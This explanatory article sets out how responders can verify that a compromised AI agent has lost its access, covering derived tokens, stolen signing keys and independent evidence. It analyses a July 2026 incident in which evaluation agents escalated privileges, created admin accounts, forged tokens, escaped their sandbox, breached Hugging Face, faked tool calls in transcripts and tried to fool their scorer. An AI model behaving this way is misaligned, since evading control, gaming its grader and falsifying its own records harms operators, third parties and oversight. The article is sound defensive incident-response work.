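# How to verify that a compromised AI agent has lost its access

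## What has to be shown before an agent counts as contained

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out, such as querying a database, sending an email or changing code. Its owner gives it passwords, keys and tokens so that it can work without a person approving every step. If someone hijacks the agent or it strays from its task, the people responding to the incident have to remove its access and verify that the removal worked.

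Security teams did this kind of work long before there were AI agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general approach for NIST, the US standards agency. It uses "containment" to mean preventing an incident from expanding, and "eradication" to mean the clean-up that may follow, such as deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and removing whatever would let the intruder back in.

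Containment and eradication are harder to separate for agents. Participants in the May 2026 meeting behind NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) worried that isolating a single host may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can use many tools and connected services, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) A key that works from one machine will often work from another, so cutting off the machine can leave the key usable. Containing an agent therefore has to include some of what Nelson and colleagues classify as eradication.

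### One request, from the agent to a database and back

In an agent that reconciles a company's invoices, the model produces a line of text asking for one customer's unpaid bills, and the program around the model recognises this as a call to its database tool. Engineers call that program scaffolding, and it counts as part of the agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding that gives it tools, possibly with several sub-agents inside.

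The scaffolding now needs a credential, meaning anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. It sends its long-lived secret to the issuer, the service that creates and revokes credentials. The issuer checks the secret and returns an access token valid for one hour. The token is a derived credential because the scaffolding used another credential to get it.

The scaffolding attaches the token to the query and sends both to the database. The database is the downstream system, which receives the credential and accepts or rejects it. In this case it accepts the token, runs the query, writes a line in its own log and returns the rows. The scaffolding adds the rows to the model's next input, and the model outputs its next action.

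The database allowed the query. The issuer had issued the token earlier, and in many set-ups the database checks a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Unless the token works only for one sender, anyone with a copy could have sent the same query and got the same rows.

### Command, record and effect

Revocation is the instruction to stop accepting a credential. Suppose an administrator disables the invoice agent in the issuer's console. Consoles tend to show a single green tick for three facts that have to be established separately: the administrator has ordered the revocation (the command), the issuer has stored the change and now lists the agent as disabled (the record), and the database rejects the agent's token (the effect).

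A command to revoke an agent's access may fail to change the issuer's records, for instance because the request timed out or the administrator was looking at the test environment. This is fairly easy to catch by checking the issuer's list again. It is harder to notice when the records show the access as revoked but the agent can still use it. Okta, a company that sells identity software, describes the "kill switch" in its product for AI agents as three manual steps: disable the agent's record, disable the linked application, and disable its authorization server. After all three, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them separately.

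If the invoice agent got its one-hour token at 14:00 and the administrator completed only the three steps at 14:10, the database could keep answering the agent's queries until 15:00. During those 50 minutes, the console would correctly show the agent as disabled, in the issuer's sense of the word. The residual window is the time after a credential is revoked during which a downstream system may still accept it or a credential derived from it. Its length depends on the kind of token and how the downstream system checks it.

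Nuclear engineers learned this distinction from the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened when pressure rose, as it should have, but then failed to close. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed while cooling water escaped through it as steam. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the indicator light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The light had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

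The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, even though the operators had evidence from downstream. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe usually ran warm because of a small leak, and the valve had just opened, so the operators attributed the reading to leftover heat. Responders who have already seen a revocation marked successful can make the same mistake when an unexpected entry appears in a database log.

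Responders need evidence from the downstream system that it no longer accepts the agent's credential, because the issuer's console can't provide that evidence. They can read the downstream system's own log or send a probe, which is a request sent to test whether the system accepts or refuses the credential.

### The four statements

A refused token is only part of what people mean when they say that an agent is contained. The full containment claim is a conjunction, so that one false statement sinks it:

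1. Every downstream system rejects every credential the agent held.
2. The agent cannot obtain new credentials.
3. Nothing the agent started is still running.
4. The evidence for the three statements above comes from independent channels, meaning sources that no credential, host or process within the agent's reach could alter, delay or silence.

None of these requirements follows from the others, because the invoice agent can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

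Suppose the agent also had a key to the company's payment provider that could only read transactions. The responders revoke the database token, close every route to new credentials and stop every process, but nobody remembers the payment key. An attacker who copied it last week can still read the transactions. The payment provider's own log, which the agent could never alter, shows the requests succeeding. One credential therefore still works, even though the evidence is independent, nothing is running and no new credential is available.

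Suppose the responders find and revoke every credential, but the agent had earlier added a line to a build script in the company's code. Even with nothing running, the next time an engineer starts a build, the build system gives the script a fresh token, and the added line sends that token to an outside address. The agent still has a route to new access, which a list of existing credentials would not show.

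The third statement is false if, before the revocation, the agent downloaded the customer table and started a background job to upload it to an address that requires no password. The upload can continue even though the database now rejects every credential and the issuer grants no new ones, because it uses neither the database nor a credential. The job is a derived process, meaning any running or scheduled activity that the agent started, such as a sub-agent, a container (a packaged program running in its own compartment), a timed job, or a copy of the agent.

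Unlike the first three statements, which describe the state of the world, the fourth is about whether anybody has grounds to believe them. Suppose the first three are true, but the responders believe them only because of a dashboard running on a server that the agent administered. The agent's access is gone, but the responders are not entitled to say so, because the dashboard would look the same if the agent had altered it to hide continued access. A team that leaves out the fourth statement may well be right about the other three, but it cannot tell whether it is.

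Responders need to prove the four statements before anyone tells colleagues, customers or a regulator that the agent's access is gone. Requiring that proof before they act would be too much to ask in an emergency. They should cut the network connection and stop the agent long before they have proved anything, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some of those steps, such as halting an infected container.

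The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include a step with a similar name, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". They are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the check before a restart as confirming that monitors, logging, egress allowlists (lists of permitted outbound destinations), shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work. The named items are mostly the operator's own barriers, and all of them could be working while a key at a payment company still worked too. The check is worth doing, but it doesn't replace a test at the systems the agent could reach.

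### Three ways an agent becomes compromised

An attacker may take over the agent by stealing its credentials or breaking into the machine it runs on. Prompt injection may also steer the agent through text it reads, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. Or the agent may act outside its instructions with no outsider involved, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Official schemes sort these cases by cause, but they draw the lines in different places. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from the May workshop, proposes two categories. "AI under attack" includes prompt injection and break-ins to the underlying infrastructure, while the other category covers malfunctions, including reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its success is scored. The joint practices use a narrower central term, "SI control incident", which covers only significant actions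 that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. An agent that emails out the customer table because of a prompt injection in an invoice has therefore not caused a control incident by that definition.

These distinctions help in deciding who should have prevented the incident or which report to file, but a database handles a valid token the same way whether a thief, a hidden instruction or the model's own bad plan is behind the request. All four statements therefore concern credentials, processes and evidence, not motives. Leaving motives out is also practical, because responders often don't know in the first hours which kind of compromise they have, and a check that depended on the diagnosis would start too late.

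An agent that malfunctioned without an attacker may need less proof of containment, but only if someone can show that no outsider has a copy of its keys. The agent may have pasted a key into a public code repository or passed it to another service, and proving that it never did so is usually harder than revoking the key and testing that the revocation worked. The cause of the incident affects where responders should look hardest. After a theft, they should expect copies of credentials in places the agent never used. After an injection, the hidden text may still be in the mailbox, where the agent could read it on its next run.

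### The agent's own account

An agent's own report that it has stopped all its tasks and lost access to the database is quick to get, but it is not enough to show that the agent is contained. An attacker who controls the agent can write that report, and injected text can dictate it. An agent that strayed on its own may give a false account, or may be mistaken because a sub-agent it started an hour ago is no longer in its context. Even an honest agent can't know that the database would refuse its token unless it has just tried to use it.

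In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security company, treats the agent's account of itself as a claim and looks for evidence in the receiving system's log, which the agent does not write. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. The same argument applies to any log the agent could write to, including the scaffolding's record of its actions if that record is on a disk where the agent had permission to change files. Such a log can look complete even if the agent has deleted entries.

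The agent's account is still useful. Nelson and colleagues define evidence broadly, as "grounds for belief or disbelief", and ask responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of whatever they collect. Responders can add to their list of things to test based on what the agent admits, but they should never shorten the list based on what it denies. For example, if the agent says it created a second payment key and no others, responders have good reason to look for that key and should still check for more.

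### How far the claim reaches

The first of the four statements covers every credential the agent held, but a team can directly test only the credentials on its list, at the systems on its list, at a particular time. A finished claim for the invoice agent might state that at 16:40 UTC on 9 March the production database, the code host and the payment provider each refused the credentials listed for them, seven in all; that the four listed processes had stopped; that the responders had closed both listed routes to new credentials; and that the evidence came from logs the agent could not change. A claim this specific lets readers check it and see what it leaves out.

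Testing the known credentials cannot show that no unknown access exists. The list of credentials comes from records and searches, so a credential that left no trace in either is never tested. Better searching makes such omissions less likely but cannot rule them out. Nelson and colleagues warn responders to look for signs of an incident on other potential targets as well as the known ones, because a superficial search may let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely without anyone noticing.

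A refusal is also evidence only for the time of the test. If access is refused at 16:40 and an engineer restores the database's user table from last week's backup at 18:00, a deleted account can come back with its old password without anyone touching the issuer's console.

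## What OpenAI's July 2026 response removed and what it missed

Access can also return without anyone restoring a backup. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI shut down an internal service that its own AI agents had taken over, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service overnight. About 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were reaching the internet again, and within a week some of them had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

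The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could install software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

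OpenAI's technical report on the incident is the main source for what the company's responders did and when. It includes a log of events in UTC, most of them timed to the minute.

### From the first alert to the rebuild

On the evening of 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the package service to turn the ordinary credential they all shared into an administrator token. Within half an hour, they had used it to create two user accounts with administrator powers. Revoking only the token would have left those accounts in place.

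The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about port sweeps, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweeps to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The test was designed to make agents attack software, so a port sweep could pass for normal behaviour. But letting the run continue meant the third statement of the containment claim, that nothing the agent started is still running, could not be true. On 29 June agents began running commands inside the service through add-on scripts they had installed. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

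The agents' traffic brought the package service down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and, according to the log, opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for packages), add-ons that could run commands, and configuration changes. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

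The rebuild did more than a password reset could have. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, limited the kinds of request they could make, and stopped giving the shared credential to new research jobs. It also deleted the agents' messages, according to the programmer Willison (2026), whose *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

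A rebuild can also remove things that nobody has noticed, as long as nobody copies the old list of users into the new service. This may have mattered here, because OpenAI mentions one unauthorised user in its description of what responders found on 5 July, while its event log records agents creating two on 26 June. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or say where the new service got its list of users.

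### How agents got out again

At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and the server returned its general code for a bad request. OpenAI doesn't say who made the attempts. The failures show only that those three requests didn't get through, which doesn't prove that the fix worked. OpenAI had also not yet restarted its cyber evaluations.

The evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came online and about 35 hours after the three failures.

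The agents got out by finding other routes through the same service. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they used a credential that responders had revoked. On 9 July the rebuilt service issued tokens valid for a year to callers that had not logged in. The repair does seem to have stopped the attack it was designed for, since later attempts to gain administrator powers failed.

Agents regained those powers at 08:46 on 13 July, just over a week after the rebuild. They used a previously unknown flaw to steal the service's signing key, the secret it uses to mark tokens as genuine, then used it to create an administrator token.

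The second statement, that the agent cannot obtain new credentials, was therefore false after the 5 July response. On 10 July an agent used its internet connection to find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, then posted them on the agents' new message board. The first statement, that downstream systems reject the credentials the agent held, may well have been true of the ones OpenAI revoked, but it is unproven because OpenAI does not describe a test in which the rebuilt service refused one of them.

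It is fairer to criticise the decision to put the same product back between the agents and the internet, and to restart the same kind of test a day later, than to blame responders for not blocking unknown flaws before the second escape. JFrog's later release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison, and a checklist written on 5 July could not have included the ones still undiscovered. Keeping the evaluations off for longer would have delayed research, but it would also have given responders time to work out how the agents had been using the service.

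The OpenAI responders who handled the 27 June alert had seen the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how significant the communication between agents was.

Revoking every credential from June would also not have changed what the model had learned. During the weeks when agents had both a message board and unintended internet access, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the later attack. The company thinks this training probably made it more obvious to the model that it could use the package service as a message board. By the afternoon of 8 July, its agents had set up a new board by a different method.

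### Hugging Face's side of the response

Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

Hugging Face responded to the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents. The company credits its detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It reports that it closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their own tokens. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, puts the rebuild at roughly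 a third of the company's infrastructure.

A longer timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July gives a less flattering account of detection. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several security layers produced signals during the attack, but that the alerts were not prioritized highly enough and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

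OpenAI reports that its access controls denied one agent's attempts to read the secrets stored in a cluster, but that other agents with different access read such secrets and copied them to a public location. A responder who looked only at the denials would have badly underestimated the theft.

The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding it, according to noze. If the company had rotated only the secrets found in that search, the first statement could have been false for the other three quarters, so its wider precautionary rotation looks sensible.

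Claims about what the agents did not do need similar care. noze reports that Hugging Face's review confirmed the agents had write access to its source code but found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but that the branch was gone before any merge. Both accounts can be true if the review describes what remained afterwards. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't rule out write access.

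Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how. Much of the material came from the agents' own logs on an outside machine they had used as a base, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion. The agents could run commands as administrator on that machine, so those logs alone would fail the fourth statement, that the evidence comes from sources the agent could not alter. Hugging Face matched them against its own platform logs, which strengthens the account, although some of those platform logs came from machines where agents had gained control.

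The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

### The leftover key and the removals of 20 July

Hugging Face's cut-off did not affect the stolen signing key at OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew of a connection, and on 17 July the company asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test run found key material in a part of the package service's cache that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for making tokens. The later agents used the key material to make a new administrator token, which the service accepted.

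This is the closest the incident comes to a revoked credential working again, but OpenAI does not report revoking the signing key between its theft on 13 July and its reuse on 19 July. The service accepted the token because it still trusted the key used to make it. Deleting the earlier administrator tokens would not have helped, because anyone with the key could make another. Nor would stopping the earlier agents, because the files they left were enough for their successors. The failure again concerned the second statement, and it began with OpenAI not discovering the theft.

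OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used the sensor credentials. Even so, the theft undermines the fourth statement for anything the tool recorded afterwards, at least until someone had replaced those credentials and checked that the sensors were working properly. This doubt does not apply to the 12:03 alert, which came before the logged theft.

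OpenAI then took the following steps:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next day |
| 20 July, first hours | Terminated six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts | Network routes from research jobs, and the research models themselves |
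| 20 July, later steps | Blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied research jobs all outbound access, and cut them off from the package service | Work that used the research models outside ExploitGym |
| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the research model family shut down and locked away the model weights | A checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that was still running |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
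| 29 July | Identified the checkpoint and shut it down | Any other copy that OpenAI had not found |

The 20 July numbers include only what responders found. OpenAI's event log gives creation times for only three administrator accounts, two on 26 June and one on 19 July, so at least 19 of the 22 have no published creation date. An outside reader therefore cannot tell how long those accounts were usable or whether any had survived the July rebuild.

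OpenAI first blocked access to the package service, then removed it from the research environment. This was probably the most convincing step, because a forged token is of little use once the service that accepted it is gone. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, which went much further than deleting accounts. Another system might still accept something the agents had taken, and the 956 secrets give a sense of how many systems might need checking.

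One of those outside systems was Hugging Face's. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked the company to rotate them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to its own breach, which led OpenAI to suspect that both companies were investigating the same incident. Willison describes the credentials as already revoked, but OpenAI's report confirms this only for those two.

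The reply is better evidence for the first statement than an entry on OpenAI's own list, because it came from the company that runs the receiving systems. But it doesn't cover everything the agents held. For example, OpenAI doesn't say what happened to the 14 user credentials from the public dataset.

The checkpoint found on 29 July is an exception to the third statement, if that statement covers copies of the agent as well as the jobs it started. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why nobody noticed it sooner, and does not accuse it of wrongdoing. But the reported shutdown of the whole family was incomplete for six days. If all the family's workloads had stopped by 23 July, it is also unclear what OpenAI still had to stop on 25 July, apart from the derived models. OpenAI does not say plainly whether the family included the different model that had reused the signing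 key.

### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI invited reviewers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the main message board. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

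The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were seeking the test's answers. But the reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that agents could fool it.

On containment, Wijk and colleagues confirm only that the transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. The transcripts show the agents losing access, which is evidence from outside Hugging Face that the cut-off had an effect. They do not show whether each stolen credential would have failed if used from somewhere else.

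The same data show why quiet logs do not prove containment. Many agent runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons the reviewers could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face did not cut access until the following day, so someone watching the traffic on 12 July could have wrongly concluded that a defence was working.

The review also gives evidence about how far the transcripts can be trusted. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another.

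The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI means that no agent changed a stored log. The reviewers found no successful case of that either. But an unedited log can still contain a false entry if the agent controlled the part of the system that produced it. The reviewers found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

The evidence has two further weaknesses. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access, so an agent could have altered messages before they were copied. The reviewers thought this unlikely but could not exclude it. The transcripts were also so long that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which is a weakness for the fourth statement because agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis, but say they may not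 have caught one.

*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. The files are useful evidence of what the agents built and stored, but they can't show whether OpenAI shut every account. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and describes that work in its own report.

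Wijk and colleagues looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost entirely at its last week. They did not cover the reuse of the signing key on 19 July, the removals on 20 July, the later shutdowns or OpenAI's planned fixes. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the shutdown dates and the figures for the pods, repositories and accounts. There is better support for the claim that Hugging Face rotated its credentials, because Hugging Face announced this on 16 July, four days before OpenAI asked.

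## Listing every credential the agent held, obtained or could create

All of the responders' later work depends on how complete their list of credentials is. The list should start with the agent's configuration, but that shows only the credentials somebody meant the agent to have. OpenAI's agents, for example, began with one ordinary credential for the package service in June 2026. Within a month they had also held administrator accounts, a signing key and other people's Hugging Face logins.

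### Issued, derived, found and created credentials

Issued credentials are those an owner deliberately gives an agent, usually a password, key or certificate for each service it needs. They appear in the agent's deployment settings, in the identity provider's list of applications and on the administration pages of the services that accept them. They are the easiest kind to find, but teams still miss some. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) warns that AI systems create service accounts, API keys, pipeline credentials and trust relationships between agents that never appear in responders' inventories. Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that helps customers during security incidents. The slides give no figures for how often inventories miss these items.

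The issuer usually logs the exchange that produces a derived credential, so its log is the place to look for one.

A found credential is one the agent came across, such as a password in a configuration file, a key in a code repository or a token that a user pasted into a chat. It may also be in memory, which for an agent includes the settings loaded into the running program, the text in the model's context and any notes saved for later runs. No issuance log shows that the agent has it, because the issuer didn't issue it to the agent. At best, the system that stored the file logged that the agent opened it.

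Agents can be very good at finding such secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and set an AI agent built for security testing to work on it. The agent had no dedicated scanning tool, and some of the prompts never mentioned credentials, but it found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. One was a cloud key that was no longer in the current files because the change right after the one that added it had deleted it. Repositories keep their old versions, so responders have to search the full history and every branch.

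Finally, an agent with enough permissions can create credentials. It might add a user account, an API key, an SSH key (which lets its holder log in to a machine), a signing key or an OAuth grant. An OAuth grant is a lasting record, under the OAuth standard, that someone has authorised a program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. A created credential often doesn't depend on the one used to make it. If the agent uses an administrator's token to add a user account, the account keeps working after the token expires. Evidence of a created credential is in the audit log of the system where the agent added it.

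### How one credential yields another

Many issuers provide a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token without further approval. Some issuers also replace the refresh token each time, so a single approval can produce a long series of both. A snapshot of the agent's memory may contain only the latest pair, and would not contain an access token that an attacker had obtained elsewhere with a copied refresh token.

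Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that works on a different system. The program sends the issuer a "subject token", which identifies the person or program it is acting for, and can add an "actor token" to identify itself. If the new token names both parties, the other system's log can show that the agent acted for a particular employee. If it names only the employee, responders who search the log for the agent's name will find nothing. The standard also doesn't guarantee that revoking the first token cancels the second.

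Cloud providers offer something similar with roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. The temporary credential the program receives is called a role session. If a second role trusts the first, the program can use its first session to get another, perhaps with wider permissions or in a different company's account. The record of that second step may be in a log that the agent's owner never sees. Two roles that trust each other need particular attention, because a program may be able to switch back and forth between them and get a new session each time.

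### Searching the graph

These links form a graph in which each credential points to those its holder obtained or could obtain with it. Michał Piszczek applies this idea to revocation in an essay summarised by Lane (2026) in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*. The agent may have used a single compromised session to obtain refresh tokens, exchange an access token, create an API key and add an administrator. Revoking the session can then work as designed while the incident continues through a link that nobody recorded.

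Responders can look for the links systematically:

1. List every credential that somebody issued to the agent.
2. For each entry, check issuance logs for credentials it produced, secret stores and files for credentials it could read, and audit logs for credentials its holder created.
3. Add anything new, noting which entry led to it and which record shows it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new entries until a full pass adds nothing.

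The search ends if the number of credentials is finite, because each is listed only once. A pass that finds no new credentials means that the available records contain no further links. Because the search relies on those records, the list can be incomplete or wrong if they are.

Expired credentials should stay on the list until someone has searched for anything created with them. A token that expired yesterday may have been used to create an API key that still works. Responders should search logs for the credential's identifier as well as the agent's machine, since an attacker may have used a copy from another machine. The search has to go back to the earliest time the compromise could have begun. If nobody knows when that was, the day the agent received its first credential is a safe starting point.

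The wording "could read" in step 2 can make the list much longer. A secret store may contain 300 keys when the agent opened only two. If the store keeps a complete read log that the agent couldn't alter, the team can reasonably deal with those two first and perhaps leave the other 298 alone. If it leaves them out, it should record that decision and the log it relied on. Without such a log, all 300 belong on the list.

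An attacker can move through several credentials before responders have assembled. In a case disclosed by Microsoft, an AI agent found an application's secret on public GitHub and used it to sign in to the company's identity service. Help Net Security reports that five minutes after starting its search, the agent was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. Responders who stopped after one pass would have identified the sign-in but not the contents of the vault.

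### A worked example

A fictional company uses a billing agent to prepare invoices. The agent reads charges from a ledger API, fetches contracts through a document gateway, keeps invoice templates in a code repository and saves finished invoices in cloud storage. Responders start the list with the two credentials the agent's owner issued to it: a client secret, which is a password for a program, and an API key for the code repository.

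On the first pass, the issuer's log shows that a finance manager approved the agent's access when it was set up. The agent presented that approval with its client secret and received a refresh token and a 60-minute access token. The access token is self-contained, so a downstream system can check it without contacting the issuer. The responders add both tokens to the list. They search every branch and old version in the code repository and find no secrets, and the code host's audit log shows no new keys or users.

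The responders follow the two new entries on the second pass. The refresh token has produced a series of access tokens, and only the latest is still valid. The cloud provider's log shows that the agent exchanged that access token for a 60-minute cloud role session, so they add the session to the list. The ledger API and the document gateway also accept the access token, but the responders find no credentials in the records the agent could read there.

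The third pass starts from the role session. No other role trusts it, so the agent could not have used it to switch roles. But the session gave the agent read access to a storage folder containing an old data-migration script with a database password in it. The storage log shows that the agent opened the script. The password would belong on the list even without that log entry, because the agent could have read it.

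On the fourth pass the responders examine the database. They find no stored keys in the tables that the password opens and no new users in the database's audit log. The search ends with six credentials:

| Credential | Origin | How the agent got it | What accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client secret | Issued | From its owner | The issuer |
| Code-repository API key | Issued | From its owner | Code host |
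| Refresh token | Derived | With the client secret and the manager's approval | The issuer |
| Access token (self-contained, 60 minutes) | Derived | With the same approval, then with the refresh token | Ledger API, document gateway and the cloud provider's token service |
| Cloud role session (60 minutes) | Derived | With the access token | Cloud storage |
| Database password | Found | In a script in cloud storage | Database |

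The configuration would have given the responders only two of the six credentials. The issuer's log would have added two more, but a team that stopped there would have missed the database, because nobody had meant the agent to use it. The table also shows that testing the five downstream systems is not enough, because the client secret and the refresh token work only at the issuer, where they can produce new access tokens.

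### Why a stolen signing key is different

An issuer signs its tokens with a private key, and downstream systems check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the private key can make validly signed tokens without the issuer, and can choose the user name, the permissions and often the expiry time. These tokens don't appear in the issuer's issuance log.

The graph search fails for a stolen signing key because the log cannot record the tokens made with it. An empty result normally means that the branch is finished, but here tokens may still exist. Responders cannot list them all either, because whoever holds the key can always make another.

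Responders should therefore record the key as covering every token that anyone could sign with it, and list every system that trusts it. Containment requires those systems to stop trusting the key, which also makes them reject the legitimate tokens it signed. This is disruptive, but the reuse of the stolen key at OpenAI shows why deleting forged tokens one at a time is not enough.

A forged token can name any user, so responders have to examine what every account did, not just the agent's own, at every system that trusts the key. The search has to go back to the earliest possible date of the theft. If someone used a forged administrator token to create an ordinary user account, that account will remain after the key is replaced.

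Comparing logs can reveal some forged tokens. If a downstream system recorded a token identifier that the issuer never issued, somebody probably forged the token. Finding no mismatch is much weaker evidence, because many systems don't log token identifiers, a forger can copy a genuine token's identifier, and an unused forged token appears in no log.

Other secrets have the same property, including the private key of a certificate authority (a service that signs digital certificates) and the secret a website uses to sign its login cookies. A presigned URL, which is a temporary link that lets anyone who has it fetch a file from cloud storage, is a milder case. A program can usually compute one by itself from its cloud credential, without leaving an issuance record. But the link can't normally do more than that credential could, and it usually stops working when the credential does.

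The billing agent could not read any signing key, so its list can stay at six.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent run by the sales software company Salesloft, to take data from hundreds of companies. Drift talks to visitors on its customers' websites and passes the visitors' details to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. To do this, it held OAuth tokens that the customers had authorised.

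The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, according to SecurityWeek, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. The guest user was a credential the attackers had created, and an investigator who searched only from the first theft of customer data, in August, would have missed its creation by more than a month. Salesloft did not explain how the attackers had got into the GitHub account, CyberScoop reported.

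*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen told the press that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*). Only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected when The Hacker News (2025) counted them in September, and the true number is probably somewhere between the two figures.

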